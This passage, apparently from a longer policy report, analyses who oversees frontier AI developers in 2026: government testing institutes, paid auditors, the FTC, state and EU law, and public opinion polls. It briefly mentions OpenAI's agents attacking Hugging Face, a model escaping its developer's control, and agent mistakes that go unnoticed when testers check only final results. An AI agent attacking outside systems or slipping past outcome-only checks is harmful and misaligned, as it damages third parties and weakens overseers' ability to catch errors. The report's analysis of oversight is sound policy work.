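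David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit by early October and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports. Robinson's criticism matters because much of the favourable evidence about OpenAI comes from the kind of documents he oversaw, though it doesn't show that those documents were false. People who resign in protest are also not a fair sample of employees, since satisfied ones seldom make the news.

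In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed that AI companies slow development together. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed him, according to Khaleej Times' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehaviour, vows transparency* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued for continued rapid development. Altman criticised companies that promise to be responsible only if others are, although OpenAI's own framework allows it to relax its safeguards in response to a rival.

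In November, Amodei argued for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and evaluators stationed inside the labs, and he would let the government block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, the Trump adviser, had called the plan "regulatory capture". That means regulation that ends up serving the companies it is meant to control, for example by imposing costs that only large firms can afford. Anthropic could well benefit this way, although it says in its own policy that rules should spare smaller developers unnecessary burdens. A company also risks little by calling for a law that Congress is unlikely to pass. But a self-interested company can still be right about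 the problem, and several of these measures would restrict Anthropic as much as its rivals. Amodei was asking the government to require of every developer some of the restraint that Anthropic had stopped promising to exercise alone.

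## AI overseers and what they can compel

Amodei's plan would place evaluators inside the frontier labs and let the government block risky training. Few overseers have that kind of power today. Government testing institutes see a model before its release only if the developer agrees, and the auditors in the White House accord will work for the companies they examine. Some authorities can penalize developers, but they mostly act on what a company has said or reported, or after something has gone wrong.

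### Government institutes that test by invitation

Britain set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2023 to assess the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others give it early access to their models under voluntary agreements, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*. The institute cannot require access, and *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that only new legislation could change this.

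Politico reported that in September 2026 the White House asked frontier labs to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) until American agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI said in a letter that month that Anthropic was limiting its Mythos 5.1 model to American organisations (The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*). AISI regained access to new models after 17 days. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, then announced that it was testing the latest generation, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but didn't name the others. When a country relies on somebody else's technology, he said, "you have to be clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*). AISI's access therefore depends on the American government as well as on the developers.

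The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in the Commerce Department. It opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice, most recently to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump's preferred term for AI. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, while OpenAI and Anthropic renegotiated older ones, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Meta, which later signed the White House accord, was not among these five companies.

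By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers frequently supply versions with reduced safeguards or none, so that testers can assess a model's underlying capabilities.

It is harder to find out what happens after a test. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, and NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of its agreements. In September 2025, for example, OpenAI reported fixing two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of hearing about them from the American centre. Neither institute is publicly known to have stopped or delayed a release. Developers have their own reasons to fix security flaws quickly, since the repairs cost little and protect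 paying customers. A finding that called for a three-month delay would be a much better test of an institute's influence.

Customers also cannot react to unpublished findings. In August, members of Congress began asking why the American centre had stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). The centre has since published guidance on methods, including a draft on 24 November about how to measure "uplift", or how much AI adds to what people could do without it, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). This guidance helps other testers, but it doesn't show which developer is more careful.

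The assessments of individual models that NIST features on its website are of Chinese systems, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Anyone can download these, so the centre could test them without the developers' permission and criticise them without risking future access. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing American models in August but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September. Outsiders can't tell that someone skipped a test if they don't know which tests the framework includes.

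At the end of November, at the prime minister's request, AISI published a letter warning that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that there is "no reliable evidence" they will be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). Publishing this was uncomfortable for an institute that needs the goodwill of AI companies. But a warning about the whole industry gives customers no reason to leave one developer for another. The government's response also left AISI's powers unchanged. Prime Minister Andy Burnham offered the institute's help to companies that want independent evaluation (10 Downing Street, *We need to draw a line in the sand*).

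The American centre is the weaker of the two. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, and in May it still had no permanent basis in law. The government pushed out one director, Collin Burns, after four days. Burns had given up shares in Anthropic to take the job, but White House officials reportedly worried about his ties to the company. His successor resigned within months. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff were reporting informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead officials to soften findings, while others think it could bring the centre more influence and money.

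Its official tasks could also conflict. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre evaluates dangerous capabilities, but it is also industry's main contact in government and is supposed to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad. A damaging report on an American model could help a foreign government argue for such regulation.

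### Auditors and evaluators whom the developer pays

Under the White House accord, each company finds its own outside auditor, and a committee of its board reads the results. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. In her example, a firm helps a developer design its safety controls, agrees to a narrow assessment of them and then issues a favourable report. Every sentence in the report might be true, but customers could easily take it as approval of the whole system.

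Desai runs Schellman, a company that sells accredited AI audits, so stricter entry requirements might bring it business. Her description of the gap is still accurate, and people who sell no audits share the concern. A developer that dislikes an auditor's findings can choose another firm next year or narrow the audit's scope. An auditor that wants to keep the contract can guess which questions to avoid, so the developer doesn't have to ask for a false report.

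Board committees have more power, since directors can order changes inside a company. But directors also have a duty to shareholders, who may gain from a fast release. Shareholders can sue directors who ignore serious warnings, although such suits rarely succeed. The risk of a suit gives a committee some reason to act on a bad report, but it may also make the committee less eager to commission an audit that is likely to produce one.

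Anthropic has gone beyond the accord's requirements. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting firm Accenture to build capacity for independent evaluation. Accenture's AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, or about $200 million a year, which is 20 times the American centre's budget.

The evaluators will work inside Anthropic with access comparable to an employee's. Asianet Newsable reports that they will be able to watch models in training, follow release decisions and speak directly to staff. They could see a manager cut a test from the schedule, so they are much better placed to catch shirking that leaves no trace in a product than an ordinary auditor, who sees only finished test results. Anthropic also says that the evaluators can report incidents and give the public a fuller account of risks,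 according to CNA.

For now, however, Anthropic pays Accenture directly. The two companies had also agreed earlier to invest jointly in a centre that designs products based on Anthropic's Claude models for Accenture's clients. Accenture has a similar interest in OpenAI, which it named as one of its primary AI partners, TechInformed reported. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic's evaluation fees, which should make it harder to intimidate than a small specialist. But a report that frightened companies away from Claude could cost Accenture sales in other parts of its business.

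Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund this work and says it wants the state or a pooled fund to pay for it eventually. It is also giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the nonprofit evaluator. METR would use its own resources, so it would have no fee to lose by reporting bad news, though it could still lose its access.

Several remedies would change who pays the auditor, who receives its report or who may do the work.

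A pooled fund would stop a developer from cutting off an auditor's income. The fund would have to choose the auditors, as the researchers in Gujarat did, because otherwise a developer could choose a lenient one. If AI companies ran the fund together, they might prefer lenient auditors as a group, since a scandal at one company can hurt the others. A compulsory levy managed by a public body would avoid this, but it would need a law. Public money doesn't guarantee independence either, as the turnover at the American centre suggests.

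Reporting to a federal agency, which Ro Khanna proposed after the White House meeting, would stop a board from hiding the findings. But the reports would matter only if the agency read them and could act on them. CAISSI is the obvious candidate, but it has no permanent head and cannot order a developer to do anything.

Accreditation would keep out incompetent auditors. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI help set the requirements and that Britain's national accreditation body certify firms that meet them. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considers the accord's lack of such a system an advantage because companies can choose specialists without the usual problems of government licensing. Its worry about licensing is reasonable in a field where methods change every few months. Accreditation also leaves the main incentive in place, since accredited auditors can want next year's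 contract just as badly.

### How a broken promise can become a legal offence

American law does not generally punish a company for breaking a promise to the public, but it does punish deception. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, can act against deceptive business practices. It has to show that:

1. the company made a claim, or left something out, in a way that was likely to mislead people;
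2. consumers who were acting reasonably could have been misled;
3. the claim mattered to their decisions, for example about whether to buy the product.

Suppose an AI company advertises that an independent auditor checks every model before release, then releases one that nobody has checked. No law required the audit, but the company may have deceived customers who chose it because of that promise. This kind of enforcement is linked to trust, because a company is much harder to punish for breaking a safety promise that doesn't affect what customers buy.

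Penalties can take years, which is a long time in a race between AI developers. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so it obtains an order and can seek fines if the company breaks it. In 2011 the agency accused Facebook, now Meta, of telling users that they could keep information private and then repeatedly letting others see it. Facebook accepted an order and paid no fine. Eight years later, in 2019, it agreed to pay $5 billion after the FTC accused it of violating that order.

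In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* adds that the agency asked for marketing materials, where investigators would expect to find claims that could have misled customers. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios.

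A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not show that either company broke the law. The investigation began in the summer, before the accord existed. But the companies that signed the accord knew, or soon learned, that an agency was already comparing the conduct of two of them with their public statements. State officials can bring similar cases. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI the day before Engadget's report, accusing it of violating consumer protection laws.

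The Cato Institute argues that the FTC could enforce the accord by punishing signatories that fail to live up to their commitments, because those commitments are public. Cato considers this a good way to combine flexibility with "enough teeth to punish bad actors". The argument works best for definite promises, such as hiring an auditor, where a breach is plain. It is much harder to tell when a company has failed to maintain "robust internal controls", and Cato itself asks which agency or document would determine what counts as robust.

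Companies also face less legal risk under this route if they promise less. A developer that says nothing about audits cannot deceive anyone about them. Cato notes that a new lab could decline to sign, although courts might eventually treat the accord as an industry standard. Openly withdrawing a pledge is also legally safer than quietly breaking it. The law on deception can therefore make companies more honest about their safety work without making them do more of it.

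Cato also worries that the accord leaves the government free to decide what to punish and how. For example, the government could sue for money or use export controls to keep a model out of some markets. Cato cites the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as a warning. According to Tom's Hardware, the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply chain risk in March 2026 after the company refused to loosen restrictions on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". If officials can penalise a developer for keeping its safeguards, fear of officials will not reliably make developers careful. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget describes as aimed more at advancing American leadership than at regulation.

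Even so, the FTC can demand internal documents, which no invited tester can do, and this power may matter more than a fine. The patient developer in the earlier example spends an eighth of its revenue on safety. If it faced only a 0.5% chance of discovery, a fine would have to equal about 17 years of revenue to deter it. Raising that chance to 1.6% would deter it without any fine. The FTC's investigation can have that effect only if companies expect demands for documents before anything has visibly gone wrong.

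### What the law now requires

California has the most developed American AI rules. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It requires certain developers to publish safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents and protect employees who warn of serious risks, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The largest developers must also follow the frameworks they publish, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation.

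Unlike the White House accord, SB 53 makes some of a developer's promises binding. But the developer still writes those promises and may change them if it publishes its reasons. The maximum penalty is also a tiny fraction of the $16 billion that a month's delay costs a lab in Gan's model.

The two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 regulate auditors but do not require frontier developers to hire one. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains how they work. From January 2029, anyone who audits an AI system's compliance with California law must register with the state. An auditor may not take a job if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not review its own earlier work, and it must keep its reports for at least ten years. A separate, voluntary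 scheme will give state credentials to what the law calls independent verification organisations.

The rule on business interests would raise an awkward question about Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture if it applied. It may not apply, because it covers audits of compliance with state law, and a company's voluntary evaluations may be about something else. Newsom has since ordered officials to bring some of the deadlines forward by about a year and to consider placing verification organisations inside frontier companies.

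According to Mondaq, an audit can also help reduce a company's liability for harm. That gives developers a reason to pay for one voluntarily, but they only need a certificate for this purpose. A certificate with legal value can sell even if nobody trusts it, as with credit ratings that banks had to hold, so the quality of the audits will depend heavily on how strictly California supervises the auditors.

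Mondaq's *California Signs Nation-Leading AI Chatbot And Social Media Laws* reports that a California law signed a day later requires operators of companion chatbots, which act as friends or partners, to have independent child-safety audits. The law followed years of pressure from parents over visible harm. Frontier developers have no equivalent duty to let an auditor check for dangers that might never appear.

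Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Some transparency rules followed on 2 August 2026. Under the Act as legislators adopted it, the European Commission can enforce the developers' duties from that date, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can demand documents and access to a model, and can order a company to restrict or withdraw it.

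The power to withdraw a model may deter developers more than the fines. In the earlier example, safety costs a developer 12.5% of its revenue, so it would save money by shirking even if it paid a 3% fine every year. Losing the European market would be a greater threat to a developer that earned a large share of its revenue there.

Britain has no dedicated AI law, though Narayan has said it could introduce binding rules if voluntary testing stops protecting the public. The United States has no national equivalent of SB 53 or the AI Act.

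The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield thinks that governments need better information before they can write good rules. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, observes that governments mostly know only what companies choose to disclose about how frontier models are built and behave. She proposes a national register that would require developers to tell the government, in confidence, how they trained each advanced model, what tests they ran and what dangers they know of. Developers would face penalties for fraud or omissions but would not have to meet any safety standard.

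Businesses that buy AI services would have to check that an AI model was registered, much as employers check that a new worker may legally work in the country. If officials found a serious danger, they could suspend the registration, and customers would have to stop using the model. This would remove a problem found in the theoretical models of users and developers, where each customer prefers to leave the checking to others. But because the disclosures would be confidential, the public would have to trust the officials who read them.

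### Is it trust or the threat of punishment?

These powers make it harder to attribute good conduct in 2026 to public trust. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to strengthen its safety, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*. No overseer is known to have ordered the delay. But the FTC had subpoenaed the company six weeks earlier, the British prime minister had questioned Amodei about AI risks two days before, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. The company may also have found something worrying. Any of these could explain the decision, as could a wish to keep the public's trust.

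Voluntary testing raises the same doubt. A developer may let AISI examine its models because it values a second opinion, or because refusing would strengthen the case for a British law.

Future events could help show whether OpenAI discloses incidents because it wants to be trusted or because it fears enforcement. If the FTC closes its investigation and OpenAI keeps publishing embarrassing incidents that no law requires it to reveal, that would be good evidence that it wants to be trusted. If its reports instead become rarer or blander, the threat of enforcement was probably much of the reason for them. The parts of the accord that no law covers, such as the board committees, will also reveal more about motive than the frameworks and incident reports that California and the EU already require.

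Developers faced the threat of punishment in 2026, so their good conduct that year gives little support to relying on trust alone, though they might have behaved well without the threat.

### What an overseer loses by shirking

Overseers have their own reasons to cut corners, and most would lose little by doing so. The table lists what each overseer can compel and what might keep it diligent.

| Overseer | What it can compel | What it could lose by shirking | Who might notice |
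|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Nothing | Ministers' confidence, expert staff | Its own staff, others testing the same model |
| CAISSI | Nothing | Support in Congress | Current and former staff |
| Auditor paid by the developer | Only what its contract allows | Its name with other clients | The developer, any second evaluator |
| Board committee | Changes inside the company | Directors' seats, money in lawsuits | Executives, safety staff |
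| FTC | Documents and testimony | Political support | State attorneys general with similar cases |
| California's attorney general | Compliance with SB 53, through the courts | Votes | Whistleblowers, journalists |
| European Commission | Documents, access to models, fines | Confidence of the European Parliament | Independent researchers, national governments |

The public has direct power only over California's attorney general, whom voters elect. AISI and CAISI are funded by their governments, so they lose no income when users distrust them, unlike the regulators in Alalawi and colleagues' model. Strictness may even be riskier for them than leniency, because a developer that resents a harsh report can delay their access to its next model.

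HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that developers can also limit private evaluators' access or stop using them. In the same article, the computer scientist Sayash Kapoor explains why poor testing can go unnoticed. If a tester asks an AI agent to book a flight and checks only that the booking is correct, the agent passes even if it made a serious mistake along the way. To find such a mistake, someone has to examine every step. There is still no standard way to do this, so an overseer that checks only results can say that it followed common practice.

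The most promising check on an overseer is a second overseer examining the same model. If METR and Accenture both work inside Anthropic, each has a reason to fear that the other will find what it missed. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI could check each other in the same way. One drawback of the White House's request to keep new models from the British until the Americans had finished is that it weakens this check. A second overseer helps only if it may publish its findings, or at least report them to someone other than the developer.

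Otherwise, the public depends on insiders. It learned that CAISSI's staff were reporting to the White House when two former officials told a journalist. They spoke anonymously to protect colleagues who still worked there. California's law shields employees of AI developers who report serious risks, but it does not cover the federal employees who test the developers' models.

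## What the public says about AI companies and what it does

Customers who distrust an AI company can stop using its products without waiting for a regulator or auditor to act. The risk of losing customers can keep a developer careful only if enough of them would leave. Polls show widespread distrust of AI companies, at least in the United States, yet the number of people using their products keeps rising.

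### Worry about AI

Most polls ask about AI in general. In late September 2026, just before the White House accord, the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked American adults how fast AI was developing. *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that 64% answered "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". A Reuters/Ipsos online poll of 1,277 adults, completed on 20 September, came closer to asking about companies' conduct. *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (The Straits Times) reports that 73% worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent AI from seriously harming society.

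The wording of a question strongly affects the answers. In *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, Roser (2026) compared five surveys that recruited people at random rather than accepting volunteers. All five found more negative views than positive, but the size of the gap varied. When Pew Research Center asked 3,488 adults in June whether they were more excited or more concerned about AI, 52% were more concerned, 9% were more excited and 37% took a middle option. When Ipsos asked 2,545 adults in October whether AI was good or bad for society, 57% were negative and 42% positive, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

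Opinion can also seem to move quickly. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reported that 42% of respondents viewed AI favourably and 51% unfavourably in September, compared with 46% and 45% in early October. A single poll can't reliably show whether an incident has hurt the industry.

Americans are more pessimistic about AI than people in most other countries. In Ipsos's 2026 survey of 32 countries, people in Asia and Latin America tended to be more excited about AI, and people in Europe and North America more nervous. Gault (2026) reports in *Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* that Gallup has described a "Paradox of the Worried West", in which people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tend to fear AI more.

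These polls mostly measure worry about AI, which is different from distrust of the companies developing it. Someone may fear what AI will do to jobs and still believe that a particular developer tests its models properly, or may love a chatbot and think its maker would lie about testing it.

### Trust in companies and in government

Pew asked about trust more directly in *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026). It surveyed 5,119 American adults in February and compared their answers with those from 2024.

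| Share of US adults | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 59% |
| Little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 67% |
| Use AI chatbots | 33% | 49% |
| Use ChatGPT | 23% | 44% |

Distrust of companies stayed the same between the two surveys, while chatbot use rose by about half. That growth figure is approximate because the questions about use changed slightly. Distrust also stayed the same after OpenAI adopted a clause in April 2025 that allows it to relax some safeguards if a rival does, though probably few members of the public had read it.

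Confidence in the government changed between 2024 and 2026, but apparently for reasons that had little to do with how well anyone was regulating AI. As the presidency passed from a Democrat to a Republican, the share of Democrats with little or no confidence rose from 54% to 74%, while the same share among Republicans fell from 70% to 61%. If people judge a regulator mainly by which party runs it, being diligent will earn it little trust.

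Polls about named companies raise a similar doubt about developers. In May 2026 the consultancy Veleonis and the pollster co/efficient asked 1,566 registered voters which of eight technology companies they trusted most to develop AI responsibly. Veleonis' *America's AI Leaders Built the Case for Scale Before Earning Public Trust* (2026) reports that 59% chose none of them or were unsure, while 10% chose Google, more than any other company. Overall, voters viewed Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft favourably and Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI unfavourably. Google and Microsoft may owe much of their standing to search engines and office software, and voters can't judge from those products how the companies test AI.

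Public trust rewards safety only if people trust careful developers more than careless ones. The evidence on this is mixed. Veleonis found that voters disliked Dario Amodei of Anthropic less than Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Altman less than Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. The Future of Life Institute's experts graded their companies in the same order. But a CNBC and Generation Lab poll of 1,088 Americans aged 18 to 34 found no such pattern. About 75% did not trust Amodei to handle AI responsibly, compared with about 70% for Altman, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, according to unwire.hk's *美國年輕人集體不信任 AI 巨頭* (2026). The institute's experts gave Musk's company, xAI, an F. Some respondents may have distrusted anyone who runs a large technology company.

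Common Dreams' *Opposition to AI Goes Beyond Data Centers, as Poll Shows Massive Distrust* (2026) quotes Amodei calling the public's view of AI "fundamentally a crisis of trust" that goes back decades. He thought "actually curing cancer" was one of the few things that could win trust, but a developer could do that and still skip its safety tests.

People who distrust AI companies do not necessarily trust anyone else to control them. In the Veleonis poll, 83% distrusted Congress to regulate AI responsibly. CBS News (2026) and YouGov surveyed 2,064 adults in May, and two-thirds doubted that government policy would ensure appropriate use of AI. In December 2025, Fox News asked 1,001 registered voters who should oversee AI (*Voters say go slow on AI development*), and 28% chose the technology industry, slightly more than chose state governments or Congress. Some of that support for self-regulation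 probably comes from a low opinion of the alternatives.

But people still want rules. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of adults in September 2026 favoured making AI companies meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Similarly, the voters in Aghion and colleagues' model of permits and bribes wanted regulation from officials they knew to be corrupt.

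### More than a billion users

ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to over 800 million in October 2025, Tech.eu reported. By March 2026 it had more than 900 million. OpenAI announced on 29 September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, a total that may include users of its other products. Google's Gemini app passed 1 billion monthly users in October 2026, up from 650 million a year earlier, according to PPC Land. These are the companies' own counts, and the two companies' totals are not comparable because a monthly count includes occasional users whom a weekly one misses.

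OpenAI's customer total grew by up to a third in the half-year that included its agents' attack on Hugging Face. It might have grown faster without the attack, but new customers far outnumbered any who left because of it.

Most of these people are not Americans. Even if every adult in the United States used ChatGPT weekly, they would make up less than a quarter of OpenAI's users. Americans may account for a larger share of its revenue than of its users, but a developer that lost Americans' trust could still grow in countries where people are more enthusiastic about AI.

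Many people use AI without trusting its answers, and developers earn the same subscription fee whether or not the user trusts the product. HotHardware's *Majority Of Americans Say AI Does More Harm Than Good, Poll Finds* reports a March 2026 Quinnipiac poll of 1,397 adults in which 51% used AI for research, up from 37% a year earlier, and 76% were sceptical of its accuracy.

### The boycott of ChatGPT

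In early 2026, customers turned against OpenAI over a contract with the Pentagon. Anthropic had asked the Pentagon for legal guarantees that the military would not use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The Pentagon refused. Within hours OpenAI announced its own Pentagon contract, and a campaign called QuitGPT urged people to leave ChatGPT.

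It is hard to tell how many did. QuitGPT's count passed 2.5 million in early March, but KTVU's *Boycott movement against ChatGPT grows amid OpenAI's Pentagon deal* (2026) reports that this covered people who had cancelled a subscription, promised to stop using the app or merely shared news of the boycott. NDTV's *Over 2.5 Million Users Boycott ChatGPT. Here's Why* adds that the estimate combined website signatures, social media shares and app-use data.

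The market research firm Sensor Tower measured behaviour more directly. On Saturday 28 February, the day after OpenAI announced the deal, Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at almost four times the previous day's rate. US downloads of Anthropic's Claude rose by 37% on the Friday and 51% on the Saturday, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Boycott Threat After Pentagon Deal Sparks Online Backlash*, and Claude reached the top of Apple's App Store. The fourfold rise in deletions could still represent a small share of users. If one in 2,000 deleted the app on the Friday, about one in 500 did so on the Saturday. The United States and Israel also attacked Iran that Saturday, and SlashGear's *Cries To 'Cancel ChatGPT' Grow Over Recent Department Of Defense Deal* connects the deletions with opposition to the war. The figures cover only one weekend, so they don't show how many people had reinstalled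 the app a month later.

Even if all 2.5 million had left, they would have been less than 0.3% of ChatGPT's weekly users, far below the 12.5% threshold in the earlier example. If each had paid $20 a month, OpenAI would have lost $600 million a year. If none came back, the present value of that loss would be about $6 billion at a discount factor of 0.9, well below the $16 billion that a month's delay costs a lab in Gan's model.

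OpenAI nevertheless responded within days. Altman wrote that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and the company began amending it to rule out mass surveillance and use by intelligence agencies such as the National Security Agency. This is good evidence that a developer can react to public anger long before it has lost an eighth of its customers. Perhaps OpenAI feared that many more customers would leave, or that its staff would object.

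The boycott changed the terms of OpenAI's military work, but OpenAI kept the contract and the work continued to grow. In September, the Pentagon gave 3 million military and civilian workers access to ChatGPT and xAI's Grok (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

QuitGPT was still campaigning in June, when Everything-PR's *Greg Brockman MAGA Donations* (2026) reported that 700,000 people had pledged to cancel. The higher March figure counted other things besides pledges, so the drop doesn't show that people had returned. The campaign was also drawing attention to the $25 million that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had donated to a group that supports Trump.

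People joined this boycott over politics, surveillance and war, and they learned about the contract because OpenAI announced it. Developers don't announce that they have shortened a safety test. The boycott is therefore an encouraging example of how a company responds once it has angered people, but it gives little evidence of whether people would find out about careless testing or be as angry about it.

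### Why people who distrust AI companies stay

Many people think AI is bad for the world but useful to them. In the October Ipsos poll, 57% called it bad for society, but 50% called it good for them personally. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of American adults thought chatbots helped their productivity, while 5% thought chatbots hurt it. People who stopped using AI would give up a benefit they notice every day.

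Deleting ChatGPT also does almost nothing to protect someone who fears that AI could end humanity, because more than a billion other people still use OpenAI's products. A model that escaped its developer's control would threaten customers and non-customers alike. Users in the theoretical models left checking to others for much the same reason.

Distrust of the whole industry makes leaving one company seem even more pointless. ChatGPT's users can easily switch to Gemini or Claude, and the boycott showed that some will. But a customer who thinks all developers are equally careless has no reason to prefer another one. In the Veleonis poll, a majority named no company as the most trustworthy, so they effectively had no better company to switch to.

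Some people use AI products they didn't choose. An employer that buys an AI system decides which developer its staff will use, and a Pentagon clerk who dislikes OpenAI cannot cancel the department's contract. In February 2026, 38% of employed Americans used chatbots for tasks at work. Sixty per cent of adults also read the AI summaries above search results, presumably often because they appear first on the page.

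Distrust keeps some customers away. Pew Research Center (2026) asked Americans who never use chatbots about five possible reasons. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60%, concern about their personal information for 54%, and doubt about the accuracy of the answers for 45%. About half of adults don't use chatbots, so privacy is a major reason for more than a quarter of all adults. A developer could gain many customers by reassuring them about their data and the accuracy of its answers, but better tests for dangerous abilities would not provide that reassurance.

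### Investors, large buyers, neighbours and voters

Distrust can also affect a developer through its staff and investors. Staff who resign can hurt it quickly, as OpenAI has found, and investors could refuse to fund it. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI postponed its plan to sell shares to the public and cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns. It is unclear whether investors' doubts influenced either decision. An investor who cares only about returns will mind a developer's carelessness if it leads to lawsuits, new laws or lost sales. While sales are growing, the public's low opinion gives such an investor little reason to sell.

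Large buyers have much more power than individual customers, since they can demand evidence of testing before they sign a contract. But they may want less caution. The Pentagon, the most powerful customer in the dispute of early 2026, punished Anthropic for insisting on restrictions. Anthropic's reputation for caution lost it that customer, though the same decision brought in new users.

Developers also need permission to build data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run their models. About two-thirds of Americans in the October Ipsos poll opposed new ones. A county board can refuse a site, so a few thousand angry residents may harm a developer more than a few million people who delete an app. Mark Drapeau of Veleonis calls trust "a deployment constraint for the AI industry". Yet half of the voters in his firm's survey named electricity, water or other environmental costs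 as a concern about a nearby project. A developer could satisfy these voters by paying for its own power supply, without testing its models any better.

Voters can act on the dangers of AI itself. CNA's *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously* reports that in a Reuters/Ipsos poll completed on 5 October 2026, 57% of registered voters said the Trump administration was not taking those risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54% said the same of Congress. Majorities of both Democrats and Republicans supported stricter regulation. The political scientist Matt Levendusky, quoted in ScienceBlog's *Most Americans think AI will make their lives worse*, sees "real potential rewards to either party" if it can convince the public that it has the right approach. Neither had done so by the autumn. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21% the Republicans,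 and 39% neither.

If voters do make a difference, they will mostly do it by getting laws passed or making companies fear new laws. Public distrust would then work by producing enforcement, not by replacing it.

### Does losing trust make a developer safer?

Polls can't show whether public opinion changes what AI developers do, because they measure only what people think. Few pollsters ask about a particular company repeatedly, and small changes are hard to interpret. For example, the share of Americans who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August 2026 to 39% in September. With about 1,300 respondents, a three-point rise could easily be chance.

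Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of adults who trusted businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, and from 30% to 20% among those under 30. But "businesses" includes any bank or shop that uses a chatbot, so an AI developer could reasonably ignore the result.

A better study would ask the same people about each developer before and after an incident, count how many stopped paying, and record how long the company then spent testing its next models. The attack on Hugging Face would have been a good occasion for one. OpenAI paused some of its training the following month, but its user numbers were apparently still rising, so it was probably not reacting to customers who had already left. Its leaders may have feared that customers would leave after a second attack, but a poll of the public cannot measure that fear.
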